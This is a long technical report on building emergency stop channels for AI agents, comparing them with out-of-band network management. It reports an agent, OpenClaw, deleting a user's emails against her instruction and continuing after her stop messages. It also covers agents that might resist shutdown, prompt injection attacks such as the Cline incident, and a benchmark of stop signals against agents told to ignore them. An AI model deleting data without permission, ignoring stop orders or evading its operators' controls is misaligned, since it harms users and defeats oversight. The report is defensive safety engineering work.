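What the agent does when each item fails also matters. Engineers making repairs need the channel even if everything else is down. If the aim is to stop the agent, a failure that also halts it does less harm, although nobody can inspect the agent until the service returns. The dangerous case is when the agent keeps running while the operator is locked out. Cloudflare's outage shows how easily this happens, since existing sessions continued but new logins failed. A running agent already has a session, but an engineer responding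 to an alert at night has to log in.

| Dependency | When it fails, the agent may | When it fails, the operator may |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | Continue over open connections and with addresses it has already looked up | Be unable to find the console or the login page |
| Sign-in service | Continue with the session or token it holds | Be unable to start a new session |
| Cloud account | Continue on a machine that is already running | Be unable to list, pause or delete that machine |
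| Chat application | Continue with its current task | Never see the warning |
| Staff | Continue | Have nobody available who knows the procedure |

Facebook's engineers lost many of their internal tools when they lost DNS. A simple precaution is to keep a printed or offline list of IP addresses for the hosts and console servers the operator controls. The list helps less with a cloud provider's website, which may not work without its domain name, so the operator should find out in advance which emergency tools accept an IP address.

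An emergency account that can only pause and stop agents still works when the login server fails, provided that its second factor isn't disabled by the same failure. Rogers had overlooked this for its social media accounts, which required confirmation on a device connected to the Rogers network. It promised the regulator that its crisis teams would get another way to log in.

The emergency credential for an agent should be stored outside the cloud account in which the agent runs. On 20 October 2025, a database fault at Heroku's cloud provider disrupted the provider's services in Virginia. Heroku's *Incident Review* (2025) says that this affected monitoring and provisioning, and that running Heroku's own control system in a single region made the problem worse. A stop service in a second region would be more likely to survive such a fault, and one with another provider more likely still, but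 both are useless if the credentials they need can't be reached. During Heroku's outage in June, Explo, a company that ran its software on Heroku, decided to move to Amazon's cloud, then realised that some of the passwords and keys it needed were stored only on Heroku. Explo's *June 10th, 2025* (2025) says this made the move about ten times as complicated.

*Microsoft reveals that an old bug caused the massive outage* (Moon, 2026) reports that Teams and Outlook were offline for almost a day in November 2026. A company that sends its agent alerts only through Teams would have received none in that time. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage blocked warnings of a chlorine leak at a hotel in a German theme park, and the gas injured 15 guests. Sending each serious alert by an ordinary phone call as well would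 remove this dependency. Regular test messages also help, because without them a silent channel looks the same whether it has failed or there is nothing to report.

Staff are a shared dependency if the one engineer who knows how to stop the agent is also repairing the outage, or if everyone on call uses the same mobile carrier. Rogers's experience suggests giving out SIM cards for a second carrier in advance, since distributing them is slow once the phones have stopped working. At least two people should know the procedure, and a paper copy should be somewhere they can reach without logging in. Any time spent deciding whether to stop the agent adds to the delay these problems cause.

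The list needs testing because it records only the dependencies that someone has thought of. One fairly easy test is to start a harmless agent, block one item on the list at a time, beginning with the sign-in service, and ask an engineer at home to stop the agent each time. The engineer should start from a laptop with no open sessions. Otherwise the test may succeed only because the engineer logged in that morning, and the engineer on call during a real outage may not have done so.

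## A separate path to a device that may not cooperate

The outages at Facebook and Rogers were accidents, and nothing on those networks was working against the engineers. An AI agent may work against the operator who has to stop it. The second premise of the analogy is that a device cannot disable what it cannot reach. This is true of the console cable itself, which no software on the router can cut or reroute. But the router's own software usually has to carry out the commands that arrive over the cable.

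### Path and endpoint

A control channel therefore has two parts that can fail in different ways. The path carries the operator's order to the device, and the endpoint is the component that receives it. For a stop order, the endpoint is usually also the enforcement point, the component that carries the order out.

When an engineer logs in at a console, the keystrokes travel down the cable to a serial chip in the router. A driver in the operating system reads them and passes them to the command-line process, which runs on the router's main processor. Anyone who controls the operating system can discard the keystrokes or print a false reply. A longer cable, a second carrier or a locked room around the console server would not prevent this.

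*Heavily revised in -02*, a mailing-list message containing part of a 2003 draft of Jones's requirements, calls for vendors who provide a separate management port to also give management its own processor, memory, operating system and IP software. The aim was to isolate faults. If a flood of traffic or an intruder knocked out forwarding, management would probably keep working, and a fault in management need not stop forwarding. The out-of-band requirements Jones published in 2004 omit this. They call for separate interfaces, but a vendor can serve all of them from one computer.

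Suppose an operator logs in to an agent's host over a network that carries none of the agent's traffic, and commands the operating system to kill the harness. If the agent's tools run under an ordinary user account, the command will work. If the agent has obtained administrator rights on the host, the command may fail even though the path is just as separate, because the agent can change the operating system that receives it.

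### Failure and resistance

Engineers trust what a console shows them because they don't expect a router to resist. It may fail, but the failure doesn't depend on what the engineer is trying to do. If the command line freezes, a harmless command won't work any more than a shutdown will. A device resists when its software reacts to an order in a way that defeats it. This doesn't require software that wants to survive, only a few lines of code that run whenever a shutdown begins.

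Firestarter, malware for Cisco firewalls, contains code that lets it survive an orderly shutdown. Such a shutdown gives running programs time to finish what they are doing, and Firestarter uses that time to save a copy of itself and arrange to start again. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, found that a sudden loss of power removes the malware because it has no time to do this. CISA (2026) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of Firestarter in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *New Cisco firewall malware can only be killed by pulling the plug*, the attackers got in through flaws that Cisco had patched in September 2025, and firewalls compromised before the patch could remain compromised after it.

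Cisco (2026) warns that the firewall's shutdown, reboot and reload commands all leave the Firestarter malware in place. An engineer at the console would probably have noticed nothing wrong, since the firewall accepts the command and restarts. Cisco's test for the malware also involves typing a command on the firewall, this time to search the list of running processes for a particular name. Cisco cautions that the name could change, and that a stuck but legitimate process can cause a false alarm. More thorough malware could also hide from the list. CISA asked federal agencies to send copies of their firewalls' memory, so at least the analysis took place on another machine.

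A short calculation shows how much resistance reduces the value of a device's own report. Suppose that a stop order works 90% of the time on a sound device, and that a sound device reports correctly whether the agent has stopped 99% of the time. If the device reports that the agent has stopped, the chance that it is still running is only about 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance that the device is compromised, in which case the agent always keeps running and the device always reports that it has stopped. The chance that the agent is running despite the report becomes

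(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01) / (0.05 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99)) ≈ 5.7%

This is about 50 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the device is compromised. Asking the device again does not help, because a compromised device repeats its answer. A reading from an instrument outside the device, also 99% accurate, would lower the figure to about 0.06%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the same software both receives the order and reports the result.

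Regular tests of a console port, which Cisco recommends, have a similar limit. They show that the cable, the console server and the login work, but they show little about how the device would behave if an intruder later took it over.

An AI agent, unlike malware, could resist a stop simply because it would leave a task unfinished. A model that plans its way around obstacles may treat the stop as another obstacle, much like an expired password. An attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's input could also direct it to keep running. Firestarter's reaction was written in advance, so investigators had fixed code to look for. An agent can work out a reaction while it runs, and it may react to signs that a stop is coming, such as a staff discussion in a chat channel it can read.

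An orderly shutdown is good practice when a device has failed, because it protects data, but it also gives warning, which is a problem if the device may resist. Cisco cautions that pulling the plug can corrupt the disk and leave a firewall unable to start. It lists this only as a temporary measure, does not recommend it, and advises customers to erase the device and reinstall its software. FedRAMP (2026), the US federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, nevertheless ordered providers to unplug the affected models within six days, even if they had found no sign of compromise.

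Cutting the power also destroys evidence held in memory. In the first round of these attacks, CISA's *ED 25-03* (2025) told agencies to disconnect a compromised firewall from the network immediately but leave it switched on. An operator who suspects an agent of resisting could likewise cut the host's network connection, copy its memory, and then cut its power. The agent keeps running during the copy, but it can do much less. If the operator can't isolate the host quickly, an immediate stop is probably worth more than the evidence.

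### Four endpoints

The endpoints available to an operator differ in how much of the device must still work for them to be usable and in how much the device's own software can change them.

Of the four, a console login depends on the most parts of the device. The operating system, serial driver, command-line process and login must all work, and an intruder with full control of the device can alter all of them. However, a console login is the best of the four for repairs.

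Jones suggests sending a break signal to reset a console's communication settings. On many routers, a break sent shortly after power-on also interrupts startup and opens a prompt in the boot firmware, a small program that runs before the operating system. From there an engineer can load a clean copy of the operating system.

The effect of a break depends on when it is sent, because the serial chip only detects it and software has to act on it. During startup that software is the boot firmware. Once the operating system is running, it usually handles the signal, and it may be configured to ignore breaks. On a compromised device that is already running, a break may therefore achieve no more than an ordinary keystroke. An operator who can also switch the power off and on can force a restart and send the break before the operating system loads.

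Even then, the boot firmware has to be sound. Because it is stored on the device, an intruder with enough control can sometimes rewrite it. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive 25-03* describes how the 2025 attackers altered the read-only memory of Cisco firewalls, which let their access survive restarts and upgrades.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's board that runs independently of the server's operating system, with its own processor and firmware. An administrator can use it to watch the server's screen, restart the server or cut its power. According to CISA (2023), it allows remote control even when the server is shut down. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes official guidance that the BMC starts running as soon as the server receives power.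 It therefore keeps working if the operating system crashes or is compromised. The 2003 draft proposed something similar for routers.

The BMC is less separate than it looks, because many servers have an internal connection between it and the operating system. Administrators use this connection to read temperatures or change the BMC's settings. On some of these servers, anyone with administrator rights on the host can also change the BMC's accounts and network address. An agent with those rights might lock the operator out without using the management network. Operators should disable or restrict the connection if the server allows it.

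They should also check which power command they are sending. BMCs commonly offer both a graceful shutdown, which signals the operating system to shut down, and an immediate power-off. Firestarter shows why a graceful shutdown is a poor choice against software that resists.

The fourth endpoint is a switched power outlet, which contains a relay that an operator can open remotely to cut the device's power. It depends on its own controller, network connection and relay, but on nothing inside the device. The device's software cannot block the shutoff and gets no warning of it.

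The instructions for removing Firestarter show some of the practical complications of cutting power, although they involved people pulling plugs by hand. CISA's *04/23/2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that someone asked whether the agency really wanted them to crash a running firewall by unplugging it. CISA said yes, during normal operation and not after a shutdown, and told them to disconnect both power supplies, wait one minute and reconnect them. Either supply alone can keep the firewall running, so an operator who switches off outlets instead would need to have both off at the same time.

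Some of the callers ran firewalls in pairs, in which one takes over when the other fails. CISA said they could restart one at a time to avoid downtime. That works for cleaning firewalls, but it would not stop an agent whose harness automatically moves to a standby machine. The operator would have to cut the power to both machines together or disable the takeover first.

| Endpoint | What must still work | What software on the device may alter | What the operator can observe |
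|---|---|---|---|
| Console login | Operating system, command line, login | Everything in the previous column | Whatever the device reports |
| Break during startup | Power, serial chip, boot firmware | The boot firmware, if an intruder can rewrite it | The device before its operating system loads |
| BMC | Standby power, BMC firmware, BMC's network connection | BMC accounts and settings, if the host has access to them | Screen, sensors, power state |
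| Switched outlet | The outlet's controller, relay and network connection | Nothing, unless it can reach the controller | Current drawn, if the outlet measures it |

A current reading provides the kind of outside check that the calculation above showed was needed, because a server can reduce the power it draws but can't run without any. However, the reading shows only that this machine is off. If the agent has started a copy of itself elsewhere, that copy would keep running.

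The outlet comes closest to satisfying the second premise, but it is the least useful for anything except stopping the device. Most operators will therefore need at least two endpoints, such as a login for inspection and repair and an outlet for emergencies. The endpoints should also have separate paths, because a BMC and an outlet on the same management switch both become unreachable when that switch fails.

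### The protocol break

The channel also carries data from the device back to the operator, and an intruder may try to send attacks back through it. A management Ethernet port puts the device on the management network. If 200 devices share that network, a compromised one can send packets to the other 199, the login server and the administrators' workstations unless filters block them. Engineers have to configure those filters correctly and keep them correct through every later change.

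A serial line doesn't need filters to keep a compromised router from reaching the next one through the management network. The NSA recommends console switches, also called console servers, which create what it calls a protocol break. The engineer's session crosses the management network in IP packets and ends at the console server, which extracts the typed characters and sends them down the serial cable. In the other direction, the router can send only characters, which have no destination address, so it can't direct them to another router. They all arrive at one port of the console server, which shows them to whoever has opened that port.

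This protection depends on the server treating everything it receives as text. A serial line can also carry IP packets, as dial-up internet connections did, and an engineer who sets up the line that way removes the break. The server's software also has to be sound, since it reads whatever the router sends.

The text itself can also do harm, because a compromised router could display a false login prompt and record the password that the engineer types. Kaeo found that many providers use a single emergency password for every device. At one of these providers, one false prompt could give an attacker access to the whole network, even though no packet had crossed the break. Using a different emergency password for each device would limit the damage.

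Agent platforms could build something similar. The agent's host would write its log where the operator's systems can read it, but would have no network route to those systems. The operator's systwould send the host only a small set of fixed commands. An intruder on the host could still falsify the log, but could not use the control channel to attack other hosts.

The arrangement is weaker if an AI model reads the log, as in OpenAI's emergency procedure, where an AI monitor raises the alarm. A language model takes text as input, so an agent's log can contain instructions aimed at the monitor. Restricting the log to numbers and fixed status codes would remove most of this risk, but also the details the monitor needs to judge what the agent is doing. A reasonable compromise might be to have a model read the full text and a simpler program read only the codes, with each able to raise the alarm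 independently.

### A second way in

Every control channel gives intruders another way to reach the device. Jones's out-of-band requirements assume that the management network is secure, that the connections beyond the console port are secure, and that strangers cannot get at the equipment. If so, a serial line between a console server and a router needs no encryption, but Jones still advises engineers to apply the stricter in-band protections.

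Jones's warning that a console server exposes the ports behind it still applies. In November 2026, *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, 2026) described a flaw in an Opengear console server that let researchers at the security company Armadin take full control of it without an account. From there they could access every device connected to its serial ports. They demonstrated this on their own test equipment, and Opengear has released a fix. The protocol break stops a router from attacking its neighbours through the console server, but it would not have protected the routers from the server itself.

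A login on the devices themselves would still have been some protection, unless someone had left a session open. That can easily happen on a serial line. With only the three wires that Jones's earlier draft called for, the router cannot detect that an engineer has disconnected, so it leaves the session open. Jones also requires support for idle timeouts, which close a forgotten session after a period of inactivity.

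BMCs are a more serious risk because they control more and nearly every server has one. NSA (2023) warns that an intruder can use a BMC to disable security features, alter stored data and spread malicious software across a network. Security programs on the server don't protect against this, since they run in the operating system and the BMC runs outside it. An intruder in the BMC can therefore overrule a healthy server, using the same independence that operators need when a server is compromised.

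In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC firmware to its list of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. The Stack called this a first for the industry. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw could let attackers take over a server, change its firmware and damage its motherboard. AMI had released patches in March.

*Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a conference talk in which the security researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors, most of them unpatched. About 51,000 devices responded to an internet-wide scan for the usual BMC protocol. Some of the affected controllers required no password and managed servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Two weeks earlier, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) had reported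 that more than 36,000 exposed controllers had that flaw. The scans don't show how many intruders have exploited these weaknesses, but BMCs clearly receive less care than their power over a server justifies.

To save on hardware, many servers have a single network port that the operating system and the baseboard management controller (BMC) share. After a reset or an error, the BMC can obtain an address on whatever network the port is connected to. The operator's diagram then still shows a separate management network, but the BMC is reachable over the ordinary one, where an agent running on a neighbouring server might find it.

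Joint NSA and CISA guidance recommends changing default passwords, giving each administrator a separate account, limiting which machines can contact the BMC, and blocking its access to the internet. It also recommends checking for updates monthly or quarterly, inspecting the firmware for unexpected changes, and protecting unused BMCs as if someone might switch them on. To isolate BMCs, it suggests a VLAN, which is weaker than the physical separation CISA later urged telecommunications companies to adopt.

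Most BMCs also don't connect to a company's central account system. This helps in an emergency because administrators can still log in when the sign-on service is down. But when an administrator leaves, someone has to remove their account from each BMC, either by hand or with a separate tool. An operator with hundreds of agent hosts would need such a tool, which would become a valuable target for attackers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the BMC firmware they examined and built nine working attacks.

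An intruder may also want to destroy the channel instead of using it. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Many substations contained equipment with only serial ports, which the companies reached through converters that join a serial line to an Ethernet network. The attackers disabled converters by loading faulty firmware onto them. Dale Peterson (2016), a specialist in industrial control security, explains that this also overwrote the function for loading new firmware, so engineers could not repair the converters remotely and probably had to replace them. Even if the serial equipment behind them still worked, the control centre could no longer reach it.

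The attackers also used the remote management of backup power supplies to schedule disconnections, which helped keep a control centre without power during the outage. A switched outlet can be misused in the same way. If an agent's tools can reach the outlet's controller, the agent could switch off the monitoring server, or change the controller's password before the operator needs to log in. The controller therefore needs at least as much protection as the agent's host.

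Crews in Ukraine restored power by driving to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. The equivalent for a server in a staffed building is to have someone who knows which two cables to pull.

Giving the emergency channel fewer functions also limits what an intruder can do with it. Someone who takes over a BMC may be able to read the agent's data, replace its software and restart it under different instructions, while someone who takes over an outlet can only turn the machine off or on. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can still do harm, particularly if people depend on what the agent is running, but it doesn't give the intruder control of the agent. An operator who can thoroughly harden only one of the two should probably choose the BMC, or could disconnect the BMC from the network and rely on the outlet for emergencies.

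## Stop commands sent as messages to the agent

When something goes wrong, most people who run an AI agent type "stop" into a chat window, since they have no BMC or switched outlet for it. This is an in-band stop, a message that travels over the same path as the agent's ordinary input and works only if the model processes it and complies.

A stop command sent as a message can fail in two ways. It may not reach the model in time, for instance because the harness is in the middle of a tool call, or the model may read it and carry on. If d is the probability that the message arrives in time, and c is the probability that the model complies after reading it, the stop works with probability d × c. If both are 90%, it works 81% of the time. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so an operator can't assume that c is close to 1. Killing the harness through the host's operating system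 doesn't depend on c.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to the user's email, calendar, files and chat apps. Users can give it instructions from a phone.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway.

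Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post of 23 February, with a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands that searched the inbox and threw away the emails they found. It had labelled one of these commands a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

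Yue then ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

Accounts of the damage differ. IBTimes UK refers to thousands of messages. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The agent itself reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

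The screenshot is good evidence that the agent kept deleting emails after Yue told it to stop, but it doesn't show why. Yue thinks the size of the real inbox triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that everything the agent handles, including the emails, takes up room in it. When the window fills up, the harness compacts the older text by replacing it with a shorter summary. She believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

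This is plausible, and other users have complained of losing days of context in the same way. But the screenshot does not include the summary, and Yue did not think she had fully explained what happened. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. When she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Her question repeated the instruction, and a model can easily agree that it remembers something it has just read, so the reply is weak evidence against her explanation.

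Compaction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue's stop messages. Those messages were new, so if the model received them, they were among the most recent text in its input. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model read them and carried on or the harness had not yet delivered them.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that, by mid-2026, the harness checked for new messages only between model calls and did not interrupt a running tool call. OpenClaw also has modes in which a message waits until the whole run ends. Yue's version was several months older and may have worked differently. One of the agent's commands included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. If that loop ran inside a single tool call and her version handled messages the same way, it would have delivered her messages only after the loop finished.

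Killing the processes worked because the operating system stopped them without involving the model. Yue needed to be at the keyboard only because she had no other way into the host. A console would have let her kill the processes remotely. Even an ordinary remote login from her phone would probably have been enough, since the Mac mini's operating system was working normally.

After the incident, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file survives compaction, so the rule should last longer than the original instruction did. But the rule still works only if the model reads and follows it.

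### Stop words

Other users told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a short list of stop words and ends the run itself if it finds a match. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list previously contained six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. There was also a /stop command. A message counted only if it consisted solely of one of these. None of Yue's messages did, so the harness would have treated them all as conversation.

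The change added more than a dozen phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the harness ignore trailing exclamation marks. Those two phrases are Yue's exact words, so her posts probably prompted the change, although it doesn't mention her. One of its tests confirmed that "do not do that" would still not stop the agent. The next release (OpenClaw, 2026) recognised that phrase too, along with stop words in several other languages.

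No such list can be complete. "Stop, you're deleting my email" would still go to the model. If the harness reacted to every message containing "stop", "don't stop the backup" would end the run. A single reserved command avoids this ambiguity, but only for users who remember it. Yue, in her alarm, wrote what she might have written to a person. Jones required a console's reset method to work for someone who doesn't know the current settings, and a set of six words that the user must already know fails that requirement. A stop button, which OpenClaw has in its web interface, meets it better.

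In OpenClaw, the /stop command bypasses the model but travels through the same chat and harness as every other message, so it fails if the chat service is down or the harness has frozen. OpenClaw's documentation describes typing /stop as a way to abort "out-of-band", which is only partly true.

A stop message also fails if an intruder controls the chat. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, he said that someone who gets into a misconfigured server can filter out messages and change the agent's replies before the user sees them. An intruder could therefore make a running agent appear to have stopped.

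### Control tones on the voice line

AT&T's telephone network had a similar problem in the 1960s because it carried control signals as tones on the same lines as callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz meant that a long-distance line was idle. A caller who played this tone during a call could make the exchange at the far end behave as if the call had ended, while the caller's own connection to the line stayed open. The caller could then play more tones to set up a new call that the billing equipment did not charge for.

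The equipment needed was simple. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls that a phone hacker named John Draper could produce the right tone with a plastic whistle from a cereal box. Others imitated the tones that signalled coins dropping into a pay phone, or the tones that repair equipment used.

AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret. Each measure might defeat a particular trick, but none could solve the general problem, because callers could send any sound that the network's own equipment could. Signalling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, solved the problem by carrying control messages on a separate channel from the voices. With this system, the exchange no longer treats a 2,600 hertz whistle on the voice line as a command.

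### One input for instructions and data

Schneier argues that language models have the same flaw as the old telephone network. An agent's model receives its operator's instructions, the web pages it visits, the emails it opens and the output of its tools as one sequence of text, and any part of that text can influence what it does next. Exploiting this flaw is called prompt injection. In one of Schneier's examples, an AI email assistant receives an email with instructions to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an attacker and then delete them, and the assistant complies.

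CERT.at (2025) also connects telephone tones with language models. It illustrates the confusion with a story about an actor who slipped a marriage vow into another actor's copy of the script. The other actor spoke the vow on set, and no one could tell from the words alone whether it was part of the play or a real promise.

A forged instruction can cause harm well beyond the agent that reads it, as an attack on the coding assistant Cline shows. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on its public code repository. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The agent treated the title as an instruction. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update. According to Krebs on Security, the update installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers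 without their owners' consent.

The comparison therefore holds for forged commands. Individual tricks are easy to block once people know about them, as AT&T found with its tones, but Schneier sees no way to block the whole class. Developers label each piece of text with a role, such as user or tool, to tell the model where it came from. This helps, but the model still has to interpret the labels and can confuse one role with another. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* summarises research concluding that no amount of training will fully solve this.

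The comparison is less exact for genuine commands. A telephone exchange acted on every correct tone, whoever sent it, so AT&T could rely on its own signals. A language model's response to a message depends on everything else in its input, so a genuine command may fail as well as a forged one. An operator who relies on in-band commands is therefore exposed to forgery, as AT&T was, but without the reliability AT&T had.

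Schneier also thinks the telephone companies' solution is not available for language models, because much of their value comes from letting data change what they do. He is right about any instruction the model has to interpret. "Archive the newsletters but keep anything from my bank" has to go through the model's input, since only the model can tell which emails it applies to. A stop order requires no interpretation, so the harness or the host can receive it over a separate path, much as a telephone exchange now receives its control messages, and carry it out without the model seeing it. Yue's instruction to wait for approval could have worked similarly if the harness had refused every deletion until she approved it.

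If the stop order goes through the model's input, hostile text can interfere with it. A false stop order hidden in a web page can halt an agent that is doing useful work. Other text can contain instructions to ignore any later stop order.

### Stopping someone else's agent

Some defenders may have no other way to stop an agent. Suppose a website's owner notices an agent collecting personal data from the site. The owner doesn't know who runs the agent and has no access to its host, harness or model. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* argues that such a defender can act only through the text the agent reads, and that the weakness attackers use to hijack agents could also be used to halt them.

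This is the strongest case for in-band stopping, although the paper slightly overstates it. A website can also block the agent's connection if it can tell the agent from a human visitor. But a blocked agent can continue elsewhere, whereas a message that the model obeys ends the task.

The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures how often this works. It contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for vulnerabilities. Each request uses one of ten known ways of getting round a model's refusals. The agents work on seven simulated websites, and the second page that an agent opens contains a stop signal. The researchers compared four signals:

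- a direct command to stop, written by hand
- a legal notice citing laws against computer misuse
- a string of text that an algorithm had optimised on a smaller model to provoke refusals
- AutoGuard, a text that an automated search selected from 100 candidates, which tries to lead the model to conclude for itself that its task is illegitimate

They tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 in three configurations each: with text alone, with text and images of the pages, and with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever sets up the agent) telling the model to ignore stop signals on web pages. They also tested a version of Qwen 3.5 with its safety training removed, for a total of 13 combinations.

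A run counts as halted only if the agent stops when it first sees the signal, before doing anything harmful. The main measure excludes runs in which the model refuses the request before reaching the signal. If 40 of 100 runs end in an early refusal and 30 more halt at the signal, the halt rate is 30/60, or 50%.

On average, AutoGuard halted 47.1% of runs, the direct command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. The rates varied widely. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs by Grok-4.3 with images. Across all four signals, the average was 9% for Gemma 4 and 46% for GPT-5.2.

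An agent's owner can also weaken stop signals in advance. When the system prompt told the agents to ignore stop signals, AutoGuard's halt rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%. Removing a model's safety training weakened these two signals less. In runs by a version of Qwen without that training, AutoGuard still halted 39% and the direct command 36%. The legal notice halted almost none, presumably because it relies on a respect for the law that the model lost along with its safety training.

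The signals also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. The researchers placed them in the path of GPT-5.2 as it worked on 250 ordinary tasks:

| Signal | Harmful runs halted | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

(Both columns are for GPT-5.2. The halted runs are a share of all harmful runs, including those that the model refused early.)

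The direct command halted about half of the harmful runs and prevented nearly all of the ordinary work. AutoGuard did somewhat better, perhaps because it has the model judge the task, but it still prevented almost three quarters of the ordinary tasks. An online shop that put such a signal on every page would turn away its customers' agents. The paper suggests using signals only where agents could do the most harm, such as on payment pages or pages that export data in bulk. An operator stopping its own agent wouldn't mind that the signal also stops ordinary work, but it usually has better ways to stop the agent.

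The halt rates are also higher than the operator of a real website should expect. In KILLBENCH, the agent always sees the signal, so d is 1 and the benchmark measures only c. A real agent might never open the right page, or its harness might remove the signal. If the signal reached 60% of agents and 47% of those obeyed, it would stop only 28% of all agents. The researchers ran each combination once, so the smaller differences between signals may be chance. They did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded, and newer models may respond differently.

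Repeating the signal would probably help less than it seems, because a model that ignores it once is likely to ignore it again for the same reason. An agent with a 47% chance of stopping at each of three pages would stop at one of them 85% of the time (1 − 0.53³) if those chances were independent, but they probably aren't. The gap between Gemma 4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that whether an agent stops depends a lot on which model it uses, and repeating the signal doesn't change the model.

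KILLBENCH's results also don't show how often an agent would obey its own user, because its signals came from web pages, which a well-trained model should not take orders from. Yue's messages came from the person the agent was working for, whom developers train models to obey. Once the model has read it, a user's stop message probably has a better chance of being obeyed than one from a web page.

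This difference will become a problem for the website's owner. Developers are trying to make models ignore instructions in web pages because attackers use them to hijack agents, and a model that ignores all such instructions will also ignore a stop signal. The paper acknowledges that a stop signal would have to get past these defences, and calls such signals a stopgap. It describes an authenticated channel, through which a website could tell agents what they may not do, as preferable. Companies that want other people's websites to welcome their agents might well adopt such a channel, but someone who runs an agent to steal data could use a harness that ignores it.

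## What "cannot route around" requires

An operator has better ways to stop its own agent than a message in the agent's input, because the operator controls the host, network and accounts that the agent uses. It can use these to aim for a stop that the agent cannot route around. "Cannot route around" can mean either that the agent cannot block the order or that the agent cannot continue to have effects after the order.

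An order can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. Suppose an agent starts a script that deletes old customer records one by one, and an hour later an operator kills the harness through the host's operating system. Nothing the agent did could have prevented the kill, but the deletions continue because the script runs as a separate process that doesn't need the harness. Conversely, an agent might ignore every order to shut down but do little harm because a firewall keeps it from reaching anything.

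A shutdown order cannot undo an effect that has already left the agent's host. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that checks everything entering or leaving the host, treats changes to stored data differently from messages to outside parties. The host can hold a data change in a staging area until the monitor approves it. It can also delay or block a message, but the effect is irreversible once the message is sent. Any delay in stopping the agent therefore lets more irreversible effects through.

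### Four conditions

Suppose an agent answers a company's customer emails and updates its customer database. The agent's harness runs on one server in the company's building, under an ordinary user account. Everything the server sends to other machines goes through a gateway, a device that passes or blocks network traffic. The company also rents a cloud scheduler, a service that runs scripts at set times. In the diagram, an arrow means one component can make the next one do something.

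```

+--> model provider
harness --> operating system --> gateway +--> email service

+--> customer database

+--> cloud scheduler
```

The effects that matter are the emails and the changes to the database. To end them, the operator's stop has to meet four conditions:

- *Delivery*: the operator's path to each enforcement point avoids everything the agent can alter.
- *Integrity*: the agent cannot alter an enforcement point.
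- *Coverage*: every path from the agent to an effect crosses an enforcement point.
- *Closure*: the agent cannot create a path that crosses none.

Delivery and integrity keep the agent from blocking the shutdown order. Ending the agent's effects also requires coverage and closure.

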